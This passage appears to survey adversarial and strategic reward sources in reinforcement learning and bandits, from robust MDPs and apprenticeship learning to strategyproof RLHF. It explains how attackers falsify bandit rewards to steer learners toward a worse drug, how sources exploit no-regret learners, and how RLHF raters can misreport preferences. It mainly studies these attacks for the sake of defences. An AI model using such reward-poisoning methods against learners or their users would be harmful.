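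In the example, the constant is ln 2, or 0.693. With the entropy bonus, the learner's objective is 1.313 instead of the 0.620 it has with the KL penalty, and the adversary raises both rewards, from (1, 0) to (1.313, 1.313). The policy is now guaranteed to earn at least 1.313 under every reward function in the new set. The set therefore excludes (1, 0), under which the policy earns only 0.731. A larger bonus raises the guaranteed minimum, so fewer functions can meet it. With the KL penalty, the minimum is lower and the set contains the original rewards.

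Brekelmans and colleagues argue that the KL version is the right one to analyse, because people usually want protection against rewards that are lower than expected. That seems right for interpreting the result, but the choice changes only the figure used as a guarantee, not the reward the policy receives under any given reward function.

Eysenbach and Levine have a separate result about changes to the transitions. They trained simulated robots to push an object to a goal, then put obstacles in the way. A robot trained with an entropy bonus used many routes and often got around the obstacles, while one trained without it almost always hit them. Their theorem guarantees robustness to changed transitions only if the learner trains on a more pessimistic version of the reward function. Under that condition, a larger bonus extends the guarantee to a larger set of changes. They also found that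 the entropy bonus had to be relatively large to give any robustness.

### Learning from an expert whose rewards are unknown

In apprenticeship learning, the learner sees an expert at work but not the rewards the expert is pursuing. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire treated this as a game in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). They assumed the reward is a weighted average of known features, with unknown, nonnegative weights. An imagined adversary chooses the weights to make the learner perform as badly as possible compared with the expert.

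Suppose a driver's reward is a weighted average of speed and comfort, and the expert averages 0.5 on speed and 0.6 on comfort. The learner can drive in a fast style that scores (0.9, 0.4) or a gentle one that scores (0.4, 0.9). Each style is worse than the expert on one feature, so the adversary could put all the weight on that feature. If the learner uses the fast style 40% of the time and the gentle style otherwise, it averages 0.6 on speed and 0.7 on comfort. It then beats the expert by 0.1 whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to know them.

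The learner can beat the expert because the weights on speed and comfort cannot be negative, so more of either is never bad. If negative weights were allowed, the adversary could make any difference from the expert count against the learner, which could then do no better than match the expert's averages. The result again depends on which weights the adversary may choose. The guarantee compares the learner only with the demonstrations, so it may mislead if there are too few to show how the expert usually drives.

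Later methods replace the list of features with a neural network. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, a network learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner gets higher rewards for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's. Husain and colleagues' theorem covers any imitation method that minimises a convex measure of the difference between the learner's and the expert's state-action frequencies. The adversary then looks for a reward function that exposes this difference.

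### Goals that no fixed reward can express

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study problems in which the learner minimises a convex function of how often it visits each state and action. These *convex MDPs* include apprenticeship learning, constrained problems, and exploration for its own sake. They show that some of these goals cannot be expressed as a fixed reward function, and use the convex function's conjugate to turn them into a game between a policy player and a cost player.

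Suppose we want a robot to divide its time evenly between two rooms. No fixed reward function makes an even split the only best solution. If the function favours one room, the robot gets the most reward by staying there all the time, and if it rewards both rooms equally, every way of dividing the time is equally good. But the robot can be made to split its time evenly by having it minimise *u*² + *v*², where *u* and *v* are the fractions of its time spent in each room, because this sum is smallest when both are 1/2.

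The conjugate method rewrites the sum as a maximum over costs *k* and *l* for the two rooms:

*u*² + *v*² = max over *k* and *l* of [*ku* + *lv* − (*k*² + *l*²)/4].

The cost player's best choice is *k* = 2*u* and *l* = 2*v*, so a room's cost rises as the robot uses it more. If the robot has spent two-thirds of its time in the first room, the costs are 4/3 and 2/3, and the robot should go to the second. When the split is even, both costs are 1 and the robot is indifferent, like the learner with two actions worth 0.620.

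This is consistent with Husain and colleagues' result that the learner's policy is always optimal for the adversary's reward function. The even split is optimal when both rooms cost 1, but so is every other split. When the adversary makes all actions equally good, the learner can't use that reward function alone to choose a policy. It has to consider how the adversary would respond to other policies.

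An algorithm can find the solution by playing both sides. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019), one player sets the rewards with a low-regret algorithm, and the other uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the current rewards. Low regret ensures that the average over all the policies found is close to a solution, though the last policy may be far from one. For example, a robot that responds to the current costs goes to one room at a time, so its visits are even only over many rounds. The designer adds the reward-setting player to help the learner reach the goal, so it is an adversary only in a formal sense.

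## Reward sources that steer the learner for their own ends

A self-interested source usually cares about what the learner does. It cares about what the learner earns only because rewards influence behaviour. For example, a news site may want readers to click on sponsored articles, and a drug company may want doctors to prescribe its drug. Neither benefits directly from the learner's losses, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

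### Committing first

Suppose box B in the two-box game carries an advertisement, and the source earns 3 whenever the learner opens it. The source still pays for the prize if the learner finds it. Each cell lists the source's payoff, then the learner's reward.

| | Prize in A | Prize in B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner opens A | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Learner opens B | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, then in the only Nash equilibrium the source uses box A a third of the time and the learner opens A a third of the time. The source's average payoff is then 4/3 and the learner's is 2/3.

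Now suppose the source can announce its probabilities and is bound by them. The learner prefers B as long as the prize is in A less than a third of the time. If the source sets that probability just under 1/3, the learner always chooses B, and the source collects 3 every time and gives out about 2/3 on average, for a net of almost 7/3. Commitment therefore raises the source's average by about 1, while the learner still averages about 2/3.

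This is a *Stackelberg game*. The leader commits to a strategy, which may be mixed, and the follower plays a best response to it. The *Stackelberg value* is the most the leader can earn if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. It is never less than the leader's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game the two are equal, by the minimax theorem.

### Altering a bandit learner's rewards

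A source that can change rewards on their way to the learner has even more control. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) consider a bandit problem in which each arm has a fixed reward distribution. An attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the resulting reward, and can alter that reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to play a particular target arm, which is not the best one, while keeping the total size of its changes small. Jun and colleagues prove that the attacker can make the learner choose the target in almost all of *T* rounds with changes that total order log *T*.

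Suppose two drugs cure 60% and 40% of patients, and the attacker wants the learner to prescribe the worse one. Whenever the learner prescribes the better drug and it works, the attacker reports a failure half the time, so this drug seems to cure only 30%. The worse drug now looks better by 0.1, and each prescription of the better drug adds 0.1 to the learner's regret on the altered rewards. If this regret is 100 after 100,000 patients, the learner has prescribed the better drug only 1,000 times. The attacker has falsified about 300 results, and about 19,800 fewer patients have recovered than if every patient had received the better drug.

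The attack takes little tampering because the learner has low regret. Such a learner seldom plays an arm that looks worse, and the attacker has to alter rewards only when it does. If the learner's regret is of order log *T*, so is the amount of tampering. A learner with higher regret takes more tampering to control, but not enough to protect it. For two arms and 100,000 rounds, Exp3's regret bound is about 527, which allows at most 5,270 prescriptions of the better drug and about 1,580 falsified results. Exp3's guarantee holds against every adversary, but it applies to the rewards the learner receives, which the attacker has altered, and the learner does well on those.

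This simple attack requires the attacker to know how much better the other arms are than the target. Jun and colleagues show that an attacker who has to estimate this during play needs to change the rewards by only slightly more in total against two common algorithms. One is ε-greedy, which usually plays the arm with the best average so far and occasionally a random one. The other is UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives an arm a larger bonus the less the learner has tried it. In one simulation, an ε-greedy learner chose the worse of two arms in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it.

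### Algorithms that tolerate corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the defence of assuming a limit *C* on the total corruption and designing an algorithm whose regret, measured on the true rewards, grows slowly with *C*. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, explain that a small amount of corruption can make standard algorithms, such as UCB or those that discard arms that look inferior, give up on the best arm and fail badly. Algorithms for fully adversarial rewards are more robust, but their guarantees are much weaker when the rewards are not corrupted.

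The goal in both papers is therefore logarithmic regret on clean rewards and a guarantee that weakens gradually as corruption grows. The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues does not require the amount of corruption, *C*, as an input, and its regret bound grows linearly with *C*. They also prove that this linear growth is unavoidable for any algorithm that performs optimally on clean rewards.

If two arms differ by 0.2 in average reward and the source can change rewards by a total of *C* = 100, it can make the arms look identical for 500 rounds. During that time the learner cannot tell which is better, so it may choose the worse one half the time and lose 50 in reward, which is half of *C*. More data reduce the damage, because once the learner has played an arm 2,000 times, a total change of 100 can have moved its average by only 0.05. A learner that knows *C* can therefore wait until it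 has enough data before it discards an arm.

These guarantees are compatible with the theorem of Jun and colleagues because the two models define corruption differently. Lykouris and colleagues count the largest change to any arm in each round, even if the learner doesn't play that arm. By this measure, the attacker in the drug example makes the better drug look worse by 0.3 for all 100,000 patients, a total of 30,000. That is too much for any guarantee proportional to *C* to be useful. Jun and colleagues count only the changes in the 1,000 rounds in which the learner chose the better drug.

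A learner with logarithmic regret on every clean problem, where nobody alters the rewards, has no defence against an attacker that sees its choice before altering the reward. The altered rewards look exactly like those of a clean problem in which the attacker's target arm is the best, and the learner must keep its regret low there too. It can protect itself only by exploring more than a clean problem requires, which raises its regret on clean problems.

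Other researchers have extended the corruption model to linear bandits, dueling bandits (where the learner compares arms in pairs) and groups of learners. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends it to learners that choose ranked lists, such as search results.

### Leading a learner with low regret

A source that cannot falsify rewards may still influence them through its own moves in a game. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study how much such a source can earn against a *no-regret* learner, one whose ordinary regret grows more slowly than *T*. They prove that the source can secure an average payoff as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value, whichever no-regret algorithm the learner uses. The proof assumes that each of the learner's actions is the only best response to some mixture of the source's moves.

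The source doesn't have to announce anything, because the learner finds its best response by experience. In the advertisement game, the source can put the prize in A 30% of the time. Opening A then earns the learner 0.6 on average and opening B earns 0.7, so each opening of A adds 0.1 to its regret. As in the drug example, keeping regret low limits how often the learner can depart from what the source wants, so it must open B in nearly every round of a long game. The source then averages close to 2.3, just below the Stackelberg value of 7/3.

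Deng and colleagues also show that the source cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. If the learner has three actions, the source sometimes can. The game below is their example, with one of the learner's rewards set to 0.1. The source picks the row.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
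| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The source earns a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. To average more than zero against Right, a leader would have to play Bottom more than half the time, but then the follower would prefer Middle. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The source plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second.

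| Rounds | Source | Learner | Totals for Left, Middle and Right at the end | Source earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The source averages 0.9 a round. Middle is the best action throughout the second half, but the learner avoids it until the game ends because of its poor record in the first half. The learner still has no ordinary regret, because it earned 0 in total and no fixed action would have earned more.

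The same plan works against every *mean-based* learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total reward so far is well below the highest. Common versions of Exp3 and exponential weights are mean-based. The term comes from Mark Braverman and colleagues (2018), who studied a seller facing a buyer that learns how to bid. If the buyer is mean-based, the seller can capture the whole value of the trade, which is more than the best fixed price would earn.

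This kind of exploitation does not necessarily hurt the learner. The learner would also have earned 0 at the Stackelberg equilibrium of the three-action game. It missed a chance to earn 1 in each of the last 450 rounds by playing Middle, but a source that saw it doing so would probably have stopped playing Bottom.

### Swap regret

Swap regret measures this missed chance. It compares the learner with every rule π that replaces each action, wherever the learner played it, with some other action or with itself:

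swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [*x*_{π(*I*ₜ)}(*t*) − *x*_{*I*ₜ}(*t*)].

In the example, the learner would have earned 450 more if it had played Middle every time it played Right and kept Left unchanged, so its swap regret is 450 although its ordinary regret is zero. A learner with only two actions cannot have large swap regret if its ordinary regret is small, because the gain from exchanging the two actions is the sum of the gains from always playing the first and always playing the second, and both are small for a no-regret learner.

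Deng and colleagues prove that a source cannot average more than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret grows more slowly than *T*. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the source's moves form some mixture of Top and Bottom. If the learner would not have earned much more by replacing Right with Left or Middle throughout those rounds, Right is nearly a best response to this mixture. A leader who committed to the mixture would then earn about the same average as the source did, and no leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value. The same reasoning applies to the rounds where the learner played Left or Middle.

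Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes how such a learner would avoid the trap. The learner keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it played each action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record in which Middle earns 1 every round, so the 500 rounds of Top don't count against Middle. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret.

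The learner may need many rounds to gain this protection. Hartline gives a game in which one mistake by the learner lowers its payoff by only ε but gives the source 1, while the Stackelberg value is 0. If ε is 0.01, a learner whose swap regret averages only 0.005 a round may be making this mistake half the time, which gives the source 0.5 a round. Hartline also notes that the learner needs a stronger guarantee than low swap regret in games with private information or several stages.

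A learner with low swap regret may also be easier to lead. A source that doesn't know the learner's rewards has to watch how the learner responds to find the best strategy to commit to. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners? (2023)* constructs games in which this takes exponentially many rounds against a particular mean-based learner. The source has to repeat an action until it outweighs the whole history, so each new observation multiplies the length of the required history by a constant factor. In the same games, a source can find the strategy efficiently against a learner with low swap regret, because old rounds matter less.

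### Small gains in zero-sum games

Even in a zero-sum game, the source can earn a little more than the value of the game, up to a limit set by the learner's regret. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) calls the total excess the *strategic surplus*. In its example, a goalkeeper uses exponential weights to learn from a kicker's record, and the kicker gains 1 if the keeper dives the wrong way and loses 1 otherwise.

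A kicker who chooses sides at random averages zero, but alternating between left and right does slightly better because a kick to the left makes the keeper more likely to dive left next time, when the kicker goes right. After the second kick, the keeper's totals are level again and the cycle can restart. If the keeper's learning rate is 1/√*t* at kick *t*, the kicker gains about 99 over 10,000 kicks, or 0.01 a kick, and the average gain shrinks as play continues.

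Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis ask whether a learner can keep a reward source from steering it by adding noise, which the source can't see, to its running totals. The learner's learning rate also falls over time. Under certain conditions on the noise and the learning rule, a source that repeats one fixed strategy gains at most a constant amount, however long the game lasts. A source that alternates between strategies can still gain an amount of order √*T* over *T* rounds when the learning rate falls as 1/√*t*, provided the learner keeps responding to small changes in its totals.

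The source can also exploit the learner's average long-run response if it knows that response and the learner's update rule, and if some strategy can beat that response. The source mixes in a little of the winning strategy at a time, so that the learner hardly reacts, and again gains an amount of order √*T*.

Noise can reduce the kicker's gains without eliminating them. If errors accumulate and the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/√*t*, the errors eventually dominate the keeper's choices. The kicker's gain is then limited to order √*T*, which is less than alternating play would gain without noise. Noise is therefore not a reliable defence, though the learner loses very little per round in a long zero-sum game even without it.

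### Users who mislead their own agents

The reward source may also be the learner's owner. An advertiser, for example, might tell an automated bidder what a click is worth and leave it to compete with other bidders. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users whose no-regret agents play against each other on their behalf. A user may gain by describing their payoff falsely, even though their agent tries to maximise the payoff they describe, because the other agents are also learning and a false description can change what they learn.

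In one game, two firms make the same product and choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. Each firm reports this cost to its agent, and the agents then play repeatedly until their average behaviour approaches the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs.

| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
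| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

If the first firm reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the price falls, and the other agent learns to produce less. The first firm's true profit rises from 1/36 to 1/32, the same as that of a Stackelberg leader that commits to producing 1/4. An agent given the true cost would not keep producing 1/4, because its best response to the rival's reduced output of 1/8 would be 3/16. The false cost makes 1/4 the agent's best response, and so commits the firm to that quantity.

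The other firm has the same incentive. In the equilibrium of the game between the users, both report 2/5 and each earns 1/50, less than they would have earned if both had reported honestly. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

False reports do not always have this result. In a variant of matching pennies, each user can gain by misreporting if the other is honest, but in equilibrium both earn what they would have earned by being honest. In another game, one player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and honest reports give that player a payoff of 2. When both users misreport, both do better, with payoffs approaching 3 and 4. Kolumbus and Nisan restrict their analysis to games in which all no-regret agents approach the same average behaviour. Predicting the effect of a false report would be harder in games with several possible outcomes.

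A companion paper finds that users have a reason to misreport their values to their learning agents in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Economists value this rule because it makes honest bidding optimal for someone who bids in person, but that guarantee does not extend to the value a user reports to a learning agent.

### Teaching and incentives

The same mathematics applies when the source's goal is good for the learner or for other people. Suppose a city wants drivers to avoid a road past a school. A toll that makes the road slightly worse than the alternative has the same effect on a learner as the attacker's changes in the drug example, though the toll is public and drivers really pay it. Drivers with low regret soon take the road only rarely, so they seldom pay. The city could instead pay drivers to use the other road, but it would have to pay on almost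 every trip. Jun and colleagues make the same comparison for attacks. The total change to rewards is proportional to *T* if the attacker raises the target's reward, but grows only as log *T* if the attacker lowers the others'. Unlike a driver, who can stay at home, their learner has to choose an arm every round.

Employers face a similar problem when they design contracts for workers who learn from experience. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe work by Guruganesh and colleagues (2024) in which an employer earns more than it would with a fixed contract by changing the terms over time, so that the worker moves through its possible actions in a predictable way. This advantage can shrink if the employer doesn't know how long the relationship will last.

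A designer may also give a learner inaccurate rewards to help it. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that reinforcement learning researchers have long known a "wrong" reward function can improve a learner's results on the true one. In some Markov games, giving learners suitable internal rewards has raised all of their actual payoffs.

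## Getting truthful feedback from strategic sources

A source can steer a learner when it knows how the learner will respond to rewards. The learner's designer can use the same knowledge to choose a rule under which a self-interested source does best by being honest. Economists call this *mechanism design*. A rule is *strategyproof* if no source can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

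### Arms that keep part of what they earn

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a bandit problem in which every arm is a player. When the learner picks an arm, the arm earns a reward between 0 and 1 that nobody else sees, passes some of it to the learner and keeps the rest. The arm might be a contractor whose costs the client doesn't know, or a shop deciding how large a discount to offer. An arm that passes on more keeps less each time, but the learner may pick it more often.

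Suppose arm 1 always earns 1, arm 2 always earns 0.8, and the learner uses Exp3. If arm 1 passes slightly more than 0.8 to the learner, arm 2 can't match it, so the learner picks arm 1 almost every time. But if both arms keep everything, the learner gets the same reward from each and picks each about half the time.

| Average per round | Arm 1 keeps | Arm 2 keeps | Learner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
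| Arms compete | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Arms pass on nothing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both arms prefer the second row. The learner has no ordinary regret there, because no arm offered it anything.

Each arm still has an incentive to offer a little and take the other's share of the rounds. Suppose the arms can see each other's payments and both earn 1 a round. Each pays the learner nothing until the other pays something, and from then on pays everything it earns. If arm 1 breaks the agreement, arm 2 offers 1 in every later round. This threat works because the learner has low regret. Whatever arm 1 keeps when the learner picks it is what the learner loses by not picking arm 2, and these losses add up to at most the learner's regret. For Exp3 with two arms and 100,000 rounds, arm 1 can gain at most about 528 by breaking the agreement, compared with about 50,000 from sharing the rounds.

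Braverman and colleagues prove that the arms can also collude when they see only which arm the learner picks. The arms then aim for equal shares. An arm that has fallen behind and that the learner is less likely to pick next offers a small amount, while the other offers nothing. If the shares drift too far apart, the arm with the smaller share starts offering everything. For two arms and a learner with regret δ, the small amount is √(δ/*T*), so the learner's total is at most of order √(δ*T*). As a fraction of *T*, this bound shrinks to zero slowly. With 100,000 rounds and the smallest δ the theorem allows, the small amount is still about 0.10.

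With two arms, a version with unequal shares works for almost any pair of average rewards. With *K* arms, the proof needs the gap between the best two averages to be at most 1/*K* of the best. For example, with ten arms, an arm worth 1 would get only 0.1 a round from an equal share, so it would rather outbid a rival worth 0.8 and keep 0.2. If the arms can communicate, *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* finds a similar equilibrium against any low-regret learner (the 2024 paper bounds the learner's total at order √(*KT*δ)).

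These theorems show that a bad equilibrium exists, but not whether the same learner could do well in another one. Aiming for low policy regret doesn't solve the problem, because no learner can guarantee it against every adaptive source. Braverman and colleagues conclude that the learner must use the arms' self-interest.

### A second-price remedy

Their mechanism lets the arms compete for a long contract.

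1. Play each arm once and treat the amount it passes on as a claim about its average reward.
2. Tell the arm with the highest claim what the second-highest claim was. Play it for nearly all the remaining rounds, as long as it passes on that amount every time, and then give it one round in which it may keep everything.
3. Play each of the other arms once. Then give every arm some rounds in which it may keep everything, about *u* + ln *w* of them for a claim of *w*, where *u* is a constant.

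The second step works like a second-price auction. An arm's claim determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so the only extra contracts it can win by overclaiming are ones that cost more than they are worth. The third step gives the losers a reason to be honest. Without it, an arm that expected to lose would claim nothing, because it has to pay its claim in the first round. For a losing arm with an average reward of μ, claiming *w* costs *w* and brings in μ ln *w* plus a constant. The arm's net gain is largest when it claims exactly μ.

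Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other arms do. In nearly every round, the learner receives the second-highest average, which is 0.8 in the example. A modified version also handles arms that pass on everything they earn. The learner then receives at least the best average among those arms or the second-best among the strategic ones, whichever is higher, minus an amount that becomes negligible in a long game.

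No truthful mechanism can guarantee the learner more than the second-highest average. Suppose the second-best arm averages 0.5 and the best arm's average is one of several evenly spaced values above that. The best arm can always act as if its average were lower, so the learner must let it keep at least what it would gain by doing so. The learner could reduce that gain by playing the arm less often when it claims a low average, but would then collect less from an arm whose average really is low. To collect half of the excess over 0.5 at every level, the learner would have to play the best arm in at least 50% of rounds at the lowest level, 75% at the second, 92% at the third, and 104% at the fourth, which is impossible.

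The mechanism does all its learning at the start, so it fails if the arms' averages change later. It also assumes that an arm can pay more than it earned in a round. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) drops this assumption. *Robust and Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2023) presents algorithms that guarantee a minimum revenue even when the arms do not play an equilibrium.

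Side payments are another danger. Arm 1 would save 0.8 a round if arm 2 claimed nothing, so it could afford to pay arm 2 to do so. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows this effect in ordinary second-price auctions, where regret-minimising bidders that can pay each other may leave the auctioneer with no revenue.

### Raters and the median

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the rewards indirectly. A rater sees two outputs, such as two answers from a language model, and chooses the better one. The designer fits a *reward model*, which gives each output *y* a score *r*(*y*), to many such choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers *y* to *y*′ with probability

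σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)).

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to get high scores from the reward model. A strategic rater cares about how the policy will behave and can influence that behavior only by choosing between outputs.

Suppose three raters decide how cautious a model should be by each reporting a number from 0 to 1. Their ideals are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and each wants the result to be as close to its own ideal as possible.

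| First rater reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (honest) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.467 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Under averaging, the first rater gains by reporting 0, which moves the result from 0.6 to 0.467. The same lie doesn't change the median. A rater whose ideal is below the median can move the median only by reporting a number above it, which takes the result further from that ideal. The reverse is true for a rater whose ideal is above the median, and the middle rater's ideal is already the result. Hervé Moulin analysed such rules in 1980.

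The median may give the raters a larger total loss than the honest average, depending on how loss is measured. If a rater's loss is the squared distance from the result, the total is 0.14 at the honest average and 0.17 at the median. If the loss is the distance itself, the total is 0.6 at the honest average and 0.5 at the median. Averaging the reports may also fail to produce the honest average. The third rater has a reason to report 1, and if the first reports 0 and the second 0.5, the average is 0.5 and no rater can do better by changing their report. The designer then gets the same result as the median would have given, but has false information about two of the raters.

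### The damage one rater can do

Preferences about a model's behaviour usually vary along more than one dimension. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output. The weights differ between raters, and the designer wants the policy with the highest average reward across all raters. A rater misreports by choosing between outputs as if their weights were different.

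In their simplest example, output *a* has features (½, ½) and output *b* has (¾, 0). The first rater cares only about the first feature and the second rater only about the second. If both are honest, *a* wins with a total reward of 1 against ¾. If the first rater answers as if it also disliked the second feature, with weights (1, −1), the apparent total for *a* falls to ½ and *b* wins. The first rater's reward rises from ½ to ¾, and the second rater's falls from ½ to zero. This lie works against a method that maximises the sum of the raters' estimated rewards, and a similar one works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

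A single strategic rater can do much greater damage, making the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with a worst-case example. Suppose ten raters each value output *a* at about 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about output *b*, which it values at 0.01. Output *b* also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater pretends to care only about that feature, with the largest weight allowed, *b* wins narrowly and the total reward falls from about 1 to 0.01. The example depends on the other raters having mild preferences, since ten raters with strong ones would outweigh the false report.

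### What strategyproofness costs

Strategyproof methods also perform badly in the worst case, however much data they collect. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if voters can rank the options in any order, a strategyproof voting rule that can select three or more options must always follow the same voter. Rules that use chance can do little more than follow a randomly chosen voter or limit the choice to two fixed options.

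Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite output that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, while any one rater's favourite has a total value of 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use examples like this to prove that, with *k* raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best total.

The theorem does not rule out the median because preferences are restricted so that everyone wants a result close to their own ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues also need a restriction, so they assume that the policy can set the average amount of each feature independently, within fixed limits. Each rater then wants as much as possible of the features they like and as little as possible of those they dislike, and never has to trade one off against another. This is a strong assumption for text, where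 a longer answer usually contains more detail.

Under this assumption, they propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates).

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from its *n* comparisons.
2. Find the set of weights that remain plausible for each rater, given its answers.
3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median across raters, one feature at a time.
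4. Choose the policy whose worst-case reward over all these medians is highest.

The last step is planning against an imagined adversary, as in robust MDPs. If the weights were known exactly and the number of raters were odd, the third step would amount to a majority vote on each feature, because only the sign of the median would matter. A rater could not gain by exaggerating or by voting against its own preference.

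With estimated weights, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median. The most a rater can gain by lying is of order √(*d*/*n*) for *d* features, multiplied by a factor that measures how well the rater's comparisons cover all possible policies. Ordinary RLHF guarantees need the data to cover only the best policy, but a lie could lead the learner to any policy.

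The policy's average reward falls short of the best by at most an amount of order √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), where *k* is the number of raters and *n* is the number of comparisons from each. The second term also has another coverage factor. If the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

The first term comes from using the median instead of the average. The proof treats the two as nearly equal when there are many raters, which is right for a symmetric population but can be wrong for a skewed one. Suppose nine raters in ten give a feature a weight of 0.1 and the tenth gives it −2. The median is 0.1 but the average is −0.11, so the algorithm maximises a feature that does more harm than good. Adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't close the gap.

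### Paying for honesty

Payments can make honesty optimal and still allow the best result. The standard scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each person pays for the loss their report causes the others.

In the three-rater example, let loss be squared distance and measure money in the same units. Without the first rater, the best result for the other two is 0.7, which gives them a total loss of 0.08. If the first rater honestly reports 0.4, the result is 0.6 and the others lose 0.10, so it pays the difference, 0.02. Its own loss is 0.04, for a total cost of 0.06. If it reports 0 instead, its own loss drops to 0.004, but the others lose 0.189, so it pays 0.109 and its total cost rises to 0.113. In general, a rater's total cost is everyone's combined loss minus an amount it can't influence, so it shares the designer's goal of minimizing the combined loss.

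Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals to use payments in RLHF, often by extending VCG. One is Haoran Sun and colleagues' 2024 paper *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. Rating companies normally pay their raters, whereas VCG would charge raters with unusual opinions for their influence.

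Payments are more natural when the designer is buying something. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) consider a grid operator that pays households to shift their electricity use. Households may not be able to put a price on doing the laundry at night, but they can say which of two schedules they prefer. The operator asks each household *K* such questions, chosen to be as informative as possible. It then uses the answers to fit a Bradley–Terry model of the household's costs and calculates VCG payments from the estimates.

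A household can then gain at most on the order of *d*/√*K* by lying, ignoring logarithmic factors, so asking four times as many questions halves the possible gain. An honest household might also lose up to that much. The guarantee covers any pattern of false answers, whereas raters in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model can lie only by answering as someone with different weights would.

### Raters who always choose what they prefer

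Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to the pooled comparisons without recording who made each one. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that this method becomes strategyproof in a limiting case. They also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, and they judge the trained model by its choices between pairs of outputs drawn from the training distribution.

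The main step is to show that the trained model is as good for each rater, on average, as a lottery that picks a rater at random for every question and copies that rater's answer. Suppose raters always choose the output they prefer. Each rater then has one vote on each question, and voting for the preferred output can only make the model more likely to choose it, so lying can't help. If each rater's share of the votes is the same on every question, the result is a *random dictatorship*, in which each rater decides with a fixed probability.

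When answers are partly random, a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one of ten raters prefers A to B by 1 on a single question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest rater with this preference chooses A 73% of the time. By choosing A every time, the rater makes the model about 2.7 percentage points more likely to choose A. If the rater preferred A by 5, an honest rater would choose A 99.3% of the time, and exaggerating would add less than 0.1 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater always gains by exaggerating at any finite level of precision, and that there is no best lie because a stronger exaggeration is always slightly better.

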